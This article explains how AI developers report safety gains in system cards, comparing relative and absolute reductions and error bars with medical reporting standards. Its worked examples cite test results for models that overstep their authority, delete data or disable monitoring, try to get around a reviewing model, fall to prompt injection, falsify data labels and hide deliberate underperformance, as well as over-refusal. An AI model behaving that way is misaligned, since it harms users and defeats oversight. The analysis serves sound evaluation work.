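# Reporting standards for claimed safety improvements in language model releases

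## What a safety improvement claim says and where it is made

A safety improvement claim is a published statement that a new AI model behaves more safely than some alternative, usually the same company's previous model. Companies make these claims when they release large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of these models can now also carry out tasks on a computer. A claim may concern harmful answers (instructions for making a weapon, for example), resistance to users who try to trick the model, or unauthorised actions. Usually the company that makes the claim also built the model, chose the test and ran it. Outsiders can seldom repeat the work, so how much they can conclude depends on what the company reports.

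### System cards and launch posts

Developers make these claims mainly in system cards and launch posts. A system card, or model card, is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. A launch post is the web page that announces the model to customers.

Launch posts are written to sell the product. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) has headings on professional outputs, computer use, workflows and cybersecurity before safety, and pricing comes last. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from the same month, has a similar order but gives the price in the opening paragraphs. The detail is in the system cards, such as OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has separate sections on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement, threat modelling and safeguards.

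Regulators, developers, researchers, journalists and future users are among the audience for these documents, according to *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026), which compared eight of them from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A few people publish close readings of the cards. Four days after OpenAI released its card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) went through it section by section in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

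Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the first model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). Developers would attach these "short (one to two page) records" to the models they release, because users had very little information about how well a model performed and what it was for. The paper's two examples were cards for a detector of smiles in photographs and a detector of toxic comments. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists the nine proposed sections: the model, its intended use, relevant factors, metrics, training data, evaluation data, quantitative analyses, ethical questions, and caveats with recommendations.

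A language model that answers questions on any subject needs a longer card than a smile detector does. According to Samadi, OpenAI's March 2023 card for GPT-4 helped set the present form. Anthropic's card for Claude 4, two years later, ran to 124 pages. The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 had 319, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Cards were originally meant to describe a model, but Samadi argues that recent ones also help justify the decision to release it.

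Some cards are still short, such as OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), which is four pages long and has three tables of results. Cards also change after publication. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on September 3, and by the end of that month its change log had entries for three later dates. One entry corrected health-test scores that were wrong because of a misconfigured evaluation. Anyone who quotes a figure from a card therefore needs to give the version's date.

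### How an automated safety test runs

Many of the safety figures in a card come from automated tests, which work in four steps.

The developer first assembles a set of prompts, the messages the model must respond to. Some are single questions, and others are long conversations. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, for example, use multilingual conversations that resemble difficult cases from real use, with several rounds of prompt and reply. The model responds to each prompt, and a grader, which can be a person or a model, decides whether each response counts as a failure under the developer's rules. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the graders for disallowed content are language models that check whether the output was unsafe under OpenAI's policy.

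Grading instructions can draw fine distinctions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a rubric that OpenAI used in training to sort responses into four categories: a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style (for example, evasive or rambling), a response with disallowed content, and a safe response that is not a refusal.

Finally, the developer calculates a rate, which is the number of responses with a given verdict divided by the number of responses graded. In OpenAI's addendum of November 2025, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.853 on requests for help with non-violent wrongdoing, meaning that about 85% of its responses passed. The October version of its predecessor had scored 0.807, so the failure rate fell by 4.6 percentage points, from 19.3% to 14.7%. OpenAI built the test set around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and warns in the addendum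 that the error rates are not representative of average traffic.

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test of this kind but would be useless, so developers also measure over-refusal, which means declining acceptable requests. In an example from the GPT-4 report, someone asks where to find cheap cigarettes. An early version of the model replies that it cannot help people obtain "illegal or harmful products". The later version advises against smoking, then suggests discount shops and duty-free.

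Figures for unsafe output and over-refusal need to appear together, because a reader who saw only the safety figure would think two models equal even when one refuses more acceptable requests. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (February 2025) reports that GPT-4.5 and an earlier model, o1, both avoid unsafe output on 99% of responses in the standard test. On acceptable requests, o1 avoids over-refusal 79% of the time and GPT-4.5 only 71%.

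### One claim taken apart

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced on the launch page, *GPT-4* (2023), that the model was "82% less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content" than GPT-3.5 "on our internal evaluations". Both models are long out of date, but the claim is short and well known, and it shows how many parts such a claim has.

| Element | What a reader needs to know | What the 2023 sentence contains |
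|---|---|---|
| New model | Which model, in which version | GPT-4 |
| Comparison model | Which model serves as the yardstick, in which version | GPT-3.5, no version |
| Configuration | System prompt (the operator's standing instructions), reasoning effort, tools and safeguards during the test | Nothing |
| Test set | Which prompts, how many, and where they came from | "Internal evaluations" |
| Outcome | What counts as a failure | A response to a request for disallowed content |
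| Grader | Who or what judged the responses | Nothing |
| Size of difference | Both failure rates and the gap between them | 82%, without either rate |
| Uncertainty | The range of true values compatible with the data | Nothing |

One sentence on a launch page cannot hold all of this, so a fair test is whether a reader who follows the claim to its source can find the rest.

The technical report has a bar chart of "incorrect behavior" for GPT-4 and two older models from the GPT-3.5 generation, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo. The report does not specify which of the two its 82% figure compares GPT-4 with. The choice of comparison model can greatly change the size of a reported gain. GPT-5.1 Instant gained 4.6 points on non-violent wrongdoing over the October version of its predecessor, but 15.3 points over the August version, which scored 0.700. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI's caption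 to the same chart calls the prompts "a challenging set", so the 82% figure describes hard cases and is little evidence about everyday use. The chart has no confidence intervals and no count of prompts.

The claim also lacks printed rates, which is its most serious gap. The baseline rate is how often the comparison model fails on the same test. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether GPT-3.5 had been answering most of these requests or hardly any, and an 82% fall means something different in each case. A reader can only estimate the rates roughly from the height of the bars. OpenAI does give both rates for another test in the next sentence of the report. On RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of prompts for measuring abusive language, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 6.48% of the time. A reader can calculate the difference, 5.75 percentage points, and could in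 principle rerun the test.

The law firm Morrison Foerster repeated the 82% figure, without the chart, in a client briefing titled *GPT-4 Release*, and correctly attributed it to OpenAI. The firm could not include a baseline rate because OpenAI had not published one.

### How developers present such claims now

Cards have improved since then. In the GPT-5 card of August 2025, OpenAI paired each new model with a named predecessor and said which differences in the disallowed-content tests were statistically significant (larger than chance alone would readily produce). For gpt-5-main, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models, the significant differences from GPT-4o included two improvements, as well as regressions on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation.

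The GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026 includes most of the information listed in the table above. OpenAI names GPT-5.6 Sol as the comparison model and says it took the hard prompts from production data and ran those tests without system-level safeguards, the filters that surround a model in the finished product. It gives 95% confidence intervals for a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a model into giving harmful help). Half of those prompts came from an attacking program that was not used to generate training data. A chart plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones.

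The short versions of the claims still leave out details. In the overview of the same card, OpenAI writes that Astra received "roughly half as many flags" for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Like the 82%, this is a ratio without a baseline rate, though OpenAI does give the size of the test. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, opens by calling Astra the world's "most intelligent and aligned model", where "aligned" means roughly that the model does what its developers and users intend. The post later makes a much better claim, which includes both rates. On a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task will exceed its authority, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. However, the post specifies the configuration only for Sol, with the phrase "without production safeguards".

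Configuration is easy to overlook, but a recent outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows why a safety claim should specify it. Before release, SecureBio, which studies biological risks, received several variants of the model that shared a checkpoint (the saved state of a trained model) but had different safeguards switched on. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, with the system-level biological filters off, that rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. Whether the statement "GPT-6.2 Astra refuses such requests" was true therefore depended on the variant. Anthropic gives two configurations separate names, describing Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos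 5, for a small number of trusted partners, in its June 2026 card as one model with and without certain safeguards.

Not every card reports progress. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 performed "comparably" to Claude Opus 4.8 in its tests of harmful use, user wellbeing, child safety and bias. Mowshowitz found that the headline statements of the GPT-6.2 card included a decline in jailbreak resistance in testing, and credited OpenAI for reporting it plainly.

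### Why medicine is the comparison

Medicine has dealt with the same kind of claim for much longer. In a clinical trial, researchers give some patients a new treatment and others an alternative, such as an older drug or a placebo, and compare the results. In the most reliable trials, researchers assign the treatments at random. The company that makes the drug often pays for the trial and often helps write the report. Like an AI developer with a new model, it has good reasons to want a favourable result and knows far more about the data than its readers do.

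Trial researchers usually measure many things, such as deaths, symptoms, side effects and days in hospital. The primary outcome is the one they name beforehand as the main test of the treatment, so that they cannot later pick whichever result came out best. A reporting guideline is an agreed list of items that every report of a given kind of study should contain. The guideline for randomised trials is called CONSORT. Because trials are documented in protocols, registry entries and published papers, other researchers have compared what trial teams planned with what they reported and counted how often the two differ.

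The comparison is limited because a developer can give the same prompts to the old and new models thousands of times at modest cost, whereas a patient cannot restart an illness and try the other drug. Developers can therefore easily measure random variation in a model's answers, and they have less excuse for omitting it from a card than researchers running a trial with two hundred patients. However, repeating the test does not show how a model responds to prompts outside the set. The low cost also lets developers try many versions of a test before deciding which one to publish, which most drug companies cannot afford to do with large trials.

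## Relative and absolute reductions

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a web page from launch day, also says that Astra received "roughly half as many flags" as Sol, again without giving either rate. The counts are much further down in the system card. A reader who finds them can state the result in other ways, some of which sound far less impressive.

The counts come from 54,218 tasks that people inside OpenAI had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI kept the earlier conversation in each task fixed and had both models, Sol and Astra, write a new final turn, while another language model simulated the tools. A monitoring program graded the severity of each turn from 0 to 4. Grade 3 is for conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Sol received 73 flags at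 grade 3 or above and Astra received 34. However, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test more often, which complicates the comparison.

### Three measures of the same difference

Call the baseline rate p₀ and the new model's failure rate p₁. Then:

- absolute reduction = p₀ − p₁
- relative reduction = (p₀ − p₁) ÷ p₀
- number needed to treat = 1 ÷ (p₀ − p₁)

"Number needed to treat" is a medical term for how many patients have to take a treatment for one more of them to benefit. Akl, Oxman and colleagues explain this measure, along with relative and absolute reductions, using an osteoporosis drug in *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* (Cochrane, 2011). In their example, 10% of untreated people break a hip within three years, against 5% of people on the drug. The relative reduction is therefore 50%, the absolute reduction is 5 percentage points,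 and 20 people have to take the drug for three years to prevent one fracture. For a language model, the equivalent of number needed to treat is the number of tasks per failure avoided.

| | Severe flags (grade 3 or above) | Milder flags (grade 1 or 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.135% | 19.46% |
| Rate for GPT-6 Astra | 0.063% | 13.62% |
| Absolute reduction | 0.072 percentage points | 5.84 percentage points |
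| Relative reduction | 53% | 30% |
| Tasks per flag avoided | about 1,390 | about 17 |

Astra's relative reduction was larger for severe misbehaviour than for mild misbehaviour, but its absolute reduction was about 80 times as large for mild misbehaviour. Neither comparison shows which improvement matters more, because one deleted database can do more harm than hundreds of overconfident progress reports.

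One severe flag avoided in 1,390 tasks may seem trivial to an engineer who gives the model ten tasks a day. A company that ran ten million similar tasks would expect about 7,200 fewer severe flags. (With counts as low as 34 and 73, sampling error could move that estimate a good deal.)

The same 53% reduction could be a much larger absolute change. If Sol had misbehaved severely in half of all tasks, a 53% reduction would have lowered the rate to about 23%, and switching to Astra would have prevented roughly one severe failure for every four tasks.

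Multiples are relative figures too. In a test of whether models misrepresent their own coding work, OpenAI writes that Sol's rate exceeds Astra's "by 4x". In another, which tests whether a model admits that a search tool is missing, the difference is "10x". If these mean four and ten times as high, the relative reductions are 75% and 90%. The rates for both tests appear only in charts.

### How the unit of exposure changes the figure

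Even when a developer publishes both rates, the size of the improvement depends on what the rates count. For example, OpenAI uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to test models against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the model in something it will read, such as a web page or an email. OpenAI reports the share of queries on which the model resisted, which rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra.

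The failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a relative reduction of 94% and an absolute reduction of 3.56 percentage points. This means about one fewer successful attack for every 28 attempts against Astra.

Those are rates per query, and an agent that processes a company's email for a year may encounter many hostile messages. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the two published rates.

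| Attempts | At least one success, Sol | At least one success, Astra | Absolute reduction (percentage points) | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.77% | 0.21% | 3.6 | 94% |
| 10 | 32% | 2% | 30 | 93% |
| 100 | 98% | 19% | 79 | 81% |
| 1,000 | about 100% | 88% | 12 | 12% |

The model is the same in every row. Over a hundred attempts, the improvement reduces the chance of at least one successful attack from near certainty to one in five. Over a thousand, an attacker will probably get through either way, but the expected number of successful attacks still falls by 94%, from about 38 to about 2. The expected number is useful if each success does a small, separate harm, but the chance of at least one success matters more if a single leaked password is enough to let the attacker in.

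Published tests with repeated attempts suggest that assuming independence is too pessimistic. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong attack got past Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, ten attempts in 33.6% and a hundred in 63%. If attempts were independent, the rates would have been about 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Security writer Bruce Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces newer figures of the same kind, in which GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3.1% of the time on one attempt and 20.0% within 15, where independence would predict about 38%.

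The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Repeated attempts mostly succeed on easy scenarios that an earlier attempt had already broken, and keep failing on the hard ones. In the extreme case, where attacks always succeeded on 3.77% of scenarios and never on the rest, the chance of a breach would be 3.77% whether the attacker made one attempt or a thousand. So the table's figures for many attempts are probably too high for an attacker who repeats the same kinds of attack, though one who learns from each failure could do better.

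Gray Swan also tested Astra over repeated attempts, using 1,810 selected attacks on coding, computer use and other tools. OpenAI reports that the estimated success rate within 15 attempts per scenario was 27.0% against Sol and 8.5% against Astra. That is a relative reduction of 69% and an absolute reduction of 18.5 points, compared with 94% and 3.56 points on the internal test. The number of attempts cannot explain the whole difference between the two results, because the tests used different attacks and Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. A launch post could truthfully say that Astra cut successful injections by 94% or by 69%.

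When attempts rarely succeed, the relative reduction in the success rate hardly depends on the number of attempts, but the absolute reduction does. In the figures Schneier reproduced, the success rate on one attempt fell from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.2% for Opus 5, a relative reduction of 60% and an absolute reduction of 0.3 percentage points. Within 15 attempts, it fell from 5.5% to 2.0%, a relative reduction of 64% and an absolute reduction of 3.5 points. Comparisons between companies also need to use the same number of attempts. One attempt on Sol succeeded more often (3.1%) than 15 on Opus 5 (2.0%).

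All of these are rates per attack. Because most emails and web pages contain no attack, the rates don't measure the chance that an ordinary user's session goes wrong. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* likewise notes that the GPT-5.6 results describe OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in production.

### How readers respond to each form

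The Cochrane review combined 35 studies, with 83 comparisons, that tested whether health professionals or members of the public judged the same risks differently when they saw them in different formats. Because the studies used different scales, the reviewers divided the difference between the groups' average scores by the spread of the scores. On this measure, participants who saw a relative reduction thought the effect was larger than those who saw an absolute one did (0.41, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.79) and found it more persuasive (0.66, interval 0.51 to 0.81).

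They did not understand it better; the difference was 0.02, with an interval from −0.39 to 0.43. Professionals reacted much as the public did.

People understood the number needed to treat less well than relative reductions (by 0.73) or absolute reductions (by 0.42). "One flag avoided per 1,390 tasks" is therefore a helpful addition for a reader who is planning a deployment, but a poor choice as the only figure. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate quality, partly because none of the studies measured what people did. The studies also didn't include policymakers, who are an important audience for system cards.

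Reporting successes instead of failures also has a large effect. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well* asked general practitioners to imagine being patients offered a drug to prevent death from heart disease. When told that the drug reduced the ten-year risk by 50%, 90 of 132 doctors (68%) said they would accept it. When told that it raised the chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, only 25 of 136 (18%) did, although the benefit was the same. OpenAI reported its prompt-injection result in the second form, as a rise from 96.23% to 99.79%, which looks modest and is the least flattering way to present the improvement.

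These experiments mostly used imaginary decisions. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) used a real 2019 BBC news story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. One version reported that people who ate more than two portions a week had a 50% lower chance of the condition. The other reported a fall from 19 in 100 people to 9 in 100. Afterwards 1,093 readers answered a survey.

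Some readers of the relative version had to estimate the absolute risks. Their median guesses, 17 and 9 in 100, were close to the actual risks, but individual guesses were often far off, with a median error of 11 percentage points for the higher risk and 6 for the lower. Readers of the absolute version who had to recall the numbers had a median error of zero. Recall is easier than estimation, but readers who are given the absolute risks don't need to estimate them. Farmer and colleagues also found no sign that the absolute version made the story less interesting or harder to understand, which weakens the usual excuse for leaving out the absolute risks.

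About 80% of those readers had a degree, and most people have some experience of illness and old age to base a guess on. Few readers of a launch post have a similar basis for guessing how often a coding agent uses a credential without permission. They would probably guess a missing baseline rate less accurately, though these experiments did not test that.

### Benefits and harms in different units

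The choice between relative and absolute figures matters most when a document uses one for gains and the other for losses. Straight Statistics' *Mismatched Framing* describes a leaflet telling women that hormone replacement therapy reduced the risk of colon cancer by 50% and increased the risk of breast cancer by six in a thousand. The harm was larger than the benefit, because fewer than 12 women in a thousand would otherwise get colon cancer, and halving that risk prevents fewer than six cases in a thousand. Most readers would conclude from the leaflet that the benefit was larger, even though all its numbers were correct.

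*Improving depiction of benefits and harms* (Sedrakyan and Shih, 2007) reviewed studies in leading medical journals for this problem. Of the studies that reported both benefits and harms, one in three did not use the same measure for both. Half of all the studies did not discuss frequencies, meaning the number of people who had the outcome out of the total. Sedrakyan and Shih called the results of their brief review preliminary. The one-in-three figure includes mismatches in either direction, so it does not establish that researchers usually choose measures that favor the treatment.

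Other work found benefits and harms reported in different measures, in a way that favoured the intervention. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* quotes a US task force that gave the benefit of a bowel-cancer screening test as a 59% lower risk of death, but the risk of perforation as about one in 1,000 to 10,000 examinations. It also cites a finding that about half of cancer screening guidelines mix their measures. Drug advertisements resemble a launch post more closely, because the maker writes them. *Quality of Pharmaceutical Advertisements in Medical Journals* summarises a Canadian study in which half of the advertisements that reported changes in clinical outcomes gave a relative reduction. None gave an absolute reduction or a number needed to treat, although 41% included the data needed to calculate them.

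Some AI release documents have a similar imbalance. In the introduction to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI writes that its new cyber safeguards block "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than before, but gives no rate. It also discloses that GPT-5.6 goes beyond users' intentions in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, "though absolute rates remain low", without stating those rates. The text of the later section on this behaviour repeats the reassurance but gives no figure for the increase. The imbalance is milder in the Astra card, where OpenAI gives exact figures for the fall in severe flags but writes only that flags for searching for credentials were "more frequent".

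There are counterexamples, including one in the same GPT-5.6 card. Using a simulation based on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and that disallowed mental health responses would fall by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. The card gives relative and absolute figures for both changes, so readers can see that the changes are not equal in size. In a million responses, the rounded rates imply about 200 more failures of the first kind and 100 fewer of the second. OpenAI notes that the absolute rate of sexual content remains low, but doesn't say the same about the mental health improvement, where the rates are even lower.

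A few passages from one developer's cards can show that mismatched reporting happens, but not how common it is, whether other developers do it more, or whether anyone intends it. A better answer would need a count like Sedrakyan and Shih's, covering every release document from a fixed period and recording which measure the developer used for each improvement and regression.

### Why guidelines ask for both

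Developers should still report relative figures, mainly because they often carry over better than absolute ones from one group to another. Alonso-Coello, Carrasco-Labra and colleagues (2013), in *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk*, note that relative effects are on average more consistent than absolute ones across patients with different baseline risks. A drug that halves the risk of a stroke lowers it from 2% to 1% in one patient and from 20% to 10% in another. Doctors would need to treat 100 patients like the first to prevent one stroke, but only ten like the second. A doctor who knows the relative reduction and the patient's own risk can estimate the benefit for that patient.

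For AI tests this is a strong argument, because developers often choose prompts that earlier models handled badly. The absolute reduction on such prompts almost certainly differs from the one in everyday use, but the relative reduction might be the same. Suppose a company finds from its own logs that Sol misbehaves severely in one task out of 10,000. If the 53% relative reduction also applies to the company's tasks, switching to Astra would avoid one such failure in about 19,000 tasks.

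Whether a relative reduction carries over to a different baseline rate is an empirical question. A letter to the BMJ, *Additional reason to require reporting of underlying rates* (2011), argued that relative risks change with the baseline rate, and that the rarer an outcome is, the larger the relative difference in experiencing it tends to be.

The Astra card reports OpenAI's tests of models on realistic office tasks, with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to ask the user before acting. Without the policy, the share of tasks with a misaligned outcome (such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak) fell from 18.8% for Sol to 3.4% for Astra, a relative reduction of 82%. With the policy, which users get by default, it fell from 8.0% to 3.0%, a relative reduction of about 63%. For unauthorised transactions, the relative reduction was 82% without the policy and 42%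 with it.

In this case a lower baseline rate went with a smaller relative reduction, the opposite of the pattern in the letter. This may be because the policy already prevents many of the failures that Astra's training prevents, which leaves less for the new model to improve. A buyer who applied the 82% to the default product would overestimate the reduction.

Readers also seem to decide better when they see a result in more than one form. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (2011) describes one study in which people who saw absolute mortality, absolute survival and the relative reduction in mortality together made the most accurate decisions.

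Medical guidelines have long asked for absolute numbers. CONSORT already asked for them, where feasible, when *Ratio measures in leading medical journals* examined articles from 2003 and 2004 in six leading journals. The current version, CONSORT (2025), is stricter. For each main outcome, it requires the number of participants analysed, the result for each group, and the size of the effect with its precision. For outcomes that either happen or do not, such as a severe flag, it requires both the absolute and the relative effect. OpenAI's full account of the coding simulation gives the number of tasks, both counts, both rates and the relative reduction, so readers can find the absolute reduction by subtracting one rate from the other. The sentence in the overview could have included the rates by adding about six words, such as "0.063% of tasks, down from 0.135%".

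## Sampling error and rare failures

Even with both rates in the sentence, a reader could not tell how much of the fall from 0.135% to 0.063% was luck. Language models choose their words partly at random, so one model can score differently each time it takes the same test. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. The choice of tasks also adds luck, since another month's coding tasks would have produced different numbers of flags.

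A confidence interval shows the uncertainty due to sampling error. If researchers repeated a test many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

### An interval for the difference

In the coding simulation, Astra received 34 severe flags and Sol received 73, a ratio of 0.466. If the two sets of runs are independent, the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm (roughly, how much it typically varies by chance) is √(1/34 + 1/73), or 0.208. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives ratios from 0.31 to 0.70, so the 95% interval for the 53% relative reduction is about 30% to 69%.

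The absolute reduction of 0.072 percentage points has an interval of about 0.035 to 0.109. A company that ran ten million similar tasks could expect between 3,500 and 10,900 fewer severe flags. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, but the true reduction could be a third or two-thirds rather than "roughly half".

OpenAI ran the same kind of simulation for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model. It received 42 severe flags on 50,319 tasks, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a reported reduction of 36%. The same calculation gives an interval of 6% to 57%, so the true improvement could be very small.

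Developers who do report uncertainty usually give an interval for each model's score. Readers then look for overlap, which can mislead them. In a test with a fixed set of jailbreaks, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 81.3% of attacks seeking severe biological help (interval 77.0% to 84.9%) and GPT-6 Luna resisted 73.0% (68.3% to 77.2%). The intervals overlap slightly, but the two models could be equally robust only if chance had pushed Sol's score well up and Luna's well down in the same test.

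For independent samples, the margin of error on a difference is √(m₁² + m₂²), where m₁ and m₂ are the margins on the two scores. Here it is about 6 points, so the interval for the 8.3-point difference is roughly 2 to 14, which excludes zero. Under CONSORT, trial researchers should report the precision of the effect itself, so readers don't have to calculate it.

### Shared tasks, related tasks and repeated answers

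The interval of 30% to 69% doesn't account for both models having faced the same tasks. Some tasks are likely to make almost any model overstep, and a task on which both models are flagged adds nothing to the difference between them. A paired analysis uses the tasks on which the models differed. OpenAI doesn't report how many there were, but the two totals limit the possible number.

| Tasks where both models received a severe flag | Only Sol | Only Astra | 95% interval for the relative reduction |
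|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 | 34 | 30% to 69% |
| 20 | 53 | 14 | 36% to 66% |
| 34 | 39 | 0 | 40% to 64% |

The first row matches the independent calculation, because two unrelated models with such low rates would almost never be flagged on the same task. Any overlap makes the estimate more precise. With one more published number, readers could tell which row is closest.

The standard account of these methods for language models is *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Miller, then at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. Pairing then lowers the variance of the difference (the square of its standard error) by 2 × Cov(x_A, x_B) ÷ n, where n is the number of questions and the covariance measures how much the two models tend to score high or low on the same questions. In one of Miller's examples, the two models' scores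 have a correlation of 0.5, and pairing lowers the variance by a third without further testing. Miller recommends publishing the difference between each pair of models, its standard error and the correlation.

Related questions have the opposite effect. If ten questions concern one passage, a model that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong, so they provide less information than ten unrelated questions. A clustered standard error accounts for this. Miller calculated it for Anthropic models and found that it was 3.05 times as large as the ordinary standard error on a reading test with several questions per passage, and 1.88 times as large on a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages.

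Safety tests often have this structure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test of influence operations with 16 scenarios and ten conversations per scenario. If the ten conversations in each scenario always ended the same way, the 160 conversations would provide only as much information as 16 independent ones. At a pass rate of 80%, the margin of error would then be about 20 points instead of 6. The actual margin is presumably somewhere in between. The same problem may affect OpenAI's coding simulation. If several flagged tasks came from one project, even the widest interval in the table is too narrow.

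Repeated runs need similar care. Suppose a developer asks each of n questions K times. The variance of the average score is then

(Var(x) + E[σ²] ÷ K) ÷ n

where Var(x) is the variation between questions and E[σ²] is the average variation between answers to the same question. More repeats shrink only the second term. In an example where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, Miller finds that a second answer per question cuts the variance by a third and four answers cut it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

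Counting repeated samples of the same question as separate questions exaggerates a result's precision. In one test of whether models can hide deliberate underperformance, OpenAI used 50 tasks with three samples each and reported 95% Wilson confidence intervals, which assume independent observations. If OpenAI treated all 150 samples as independent, the intervals could be too narrow by a factor of up to 1.7.

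Later work suggests that such errors are common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Wang (2025) separated noise due to questions from noise due to answers and showed that paired analysis can be several times more powerful. The same paper reports that Messing (2026) found that typical evaluation pipelines understate standard errors by 40% to 60%. There is no evidence that this applies to OpenAI's simulation. But if the standard error calculated above were 40% too small, the interval for Astra's reduction would be 8% to 76%, and if it were 60% too small, the interval would include zero.

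### When a test finds no failures

Many of the most impressive safety results are failure rates of zero, for which the usual formula gives a misleading standard error. The formula for a rate p over n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is zero when p is zero, as if the developer knew the true rate exactly. This may be why Anthropic prints a margin of error beside most rates in its safety tables but none beside 0% or 100%.

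When a test finds no failures, the rule of three estimates how high the true failure rate could still be. If a model fails with probability p on each independent run, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% confidence limit of about 3/n. No failures in 500 runs is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%, which would mean about 6,000 failures in a product that handled a million such cases.

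Two of Astra's most striking results are zeros reported without the number of runs, so readers can't apply the rule directly. One test checks whether a model tries to get around Auto-review, a second model that blocks unsafe commands. OpenAI reports attempts in 5% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for Astra. The other test is a hacking exercise with a planted forbidden target, which Sol attacked 55.4% of the time and Astra never attacked.

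Readers can roughly estimate the number of runs for Auto-review. OpenAI also reports that Sol exploited gaps in the reviewer's setup in 0.3% of cases, and a rate that rounds to 0.3% requires at least 286 runs. If Astra had as many runs, its true rate of attempts is probably below about 1%. That would still be a large improvement on 5%, but readers should not have to infer it from a rounded percentage.

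The card's appendix on dots, OpenAI's always-on agents powered by Astra, includes counts. In a test with misleading hints, OpenAI reports a misalignment rate of "0.00%" across 151 tasks. The two decimal places suggest far more precision than 151 tasks can provide, since the upper limit is 2%. Dots also passed all 17 cases in which a user explicitly changed a permission partway through a task. With so few cases, the exact formula is more accurate than 3/n, and it gives an upper limit of 16% on the failure rate.

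The limit also depends on what counts as an independent run. In another test, an automated attacker refined malicious emails over 100 chains of attempts, and none of the 2,638 attempts succeeded. If each attempt counts as an independent run, the upper limit is 0.11% per attempt. But attempts in the same chain build on one another, and if each chain counts as one run, the limit is 3% per chain. The per-chain limit is more useful to a company worried about a persistent attacker.

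These limits assume that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only a share s of them, the limit rises to 3/(n × s). For 500 clean runs, a grader that misses one failure in five raises the limit from 0.6% to 0.75%. Feng and colleagues (2026) worked out how to calibrate an imperfect AI judge for this purpose.

### Unequal samples and the size of a test

Rare failures take more runs to find than common ones. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave two models a simulated research task on AI welfare. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100 (36%), a rate more than 200 times as high. A reader who saw only the counts, 17 and 36, would think the problem had roughly halved.

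Astra's failure rate is much more precise than Sol's because Astra was run more times. Astra's 95% interval is about 0.10% to 0.27%, and Sol's is about 27% to 46%. Almost all the uncertainty in the absolute reduction of 36 points comes from Sol's 100 runs, so another 10,000 runs of Astra would hardly make that estimate more precise. The ratio of the two rates has an interval of roughly 120 to 360, and more of its uncertainty comes from the small number of Astra failures.

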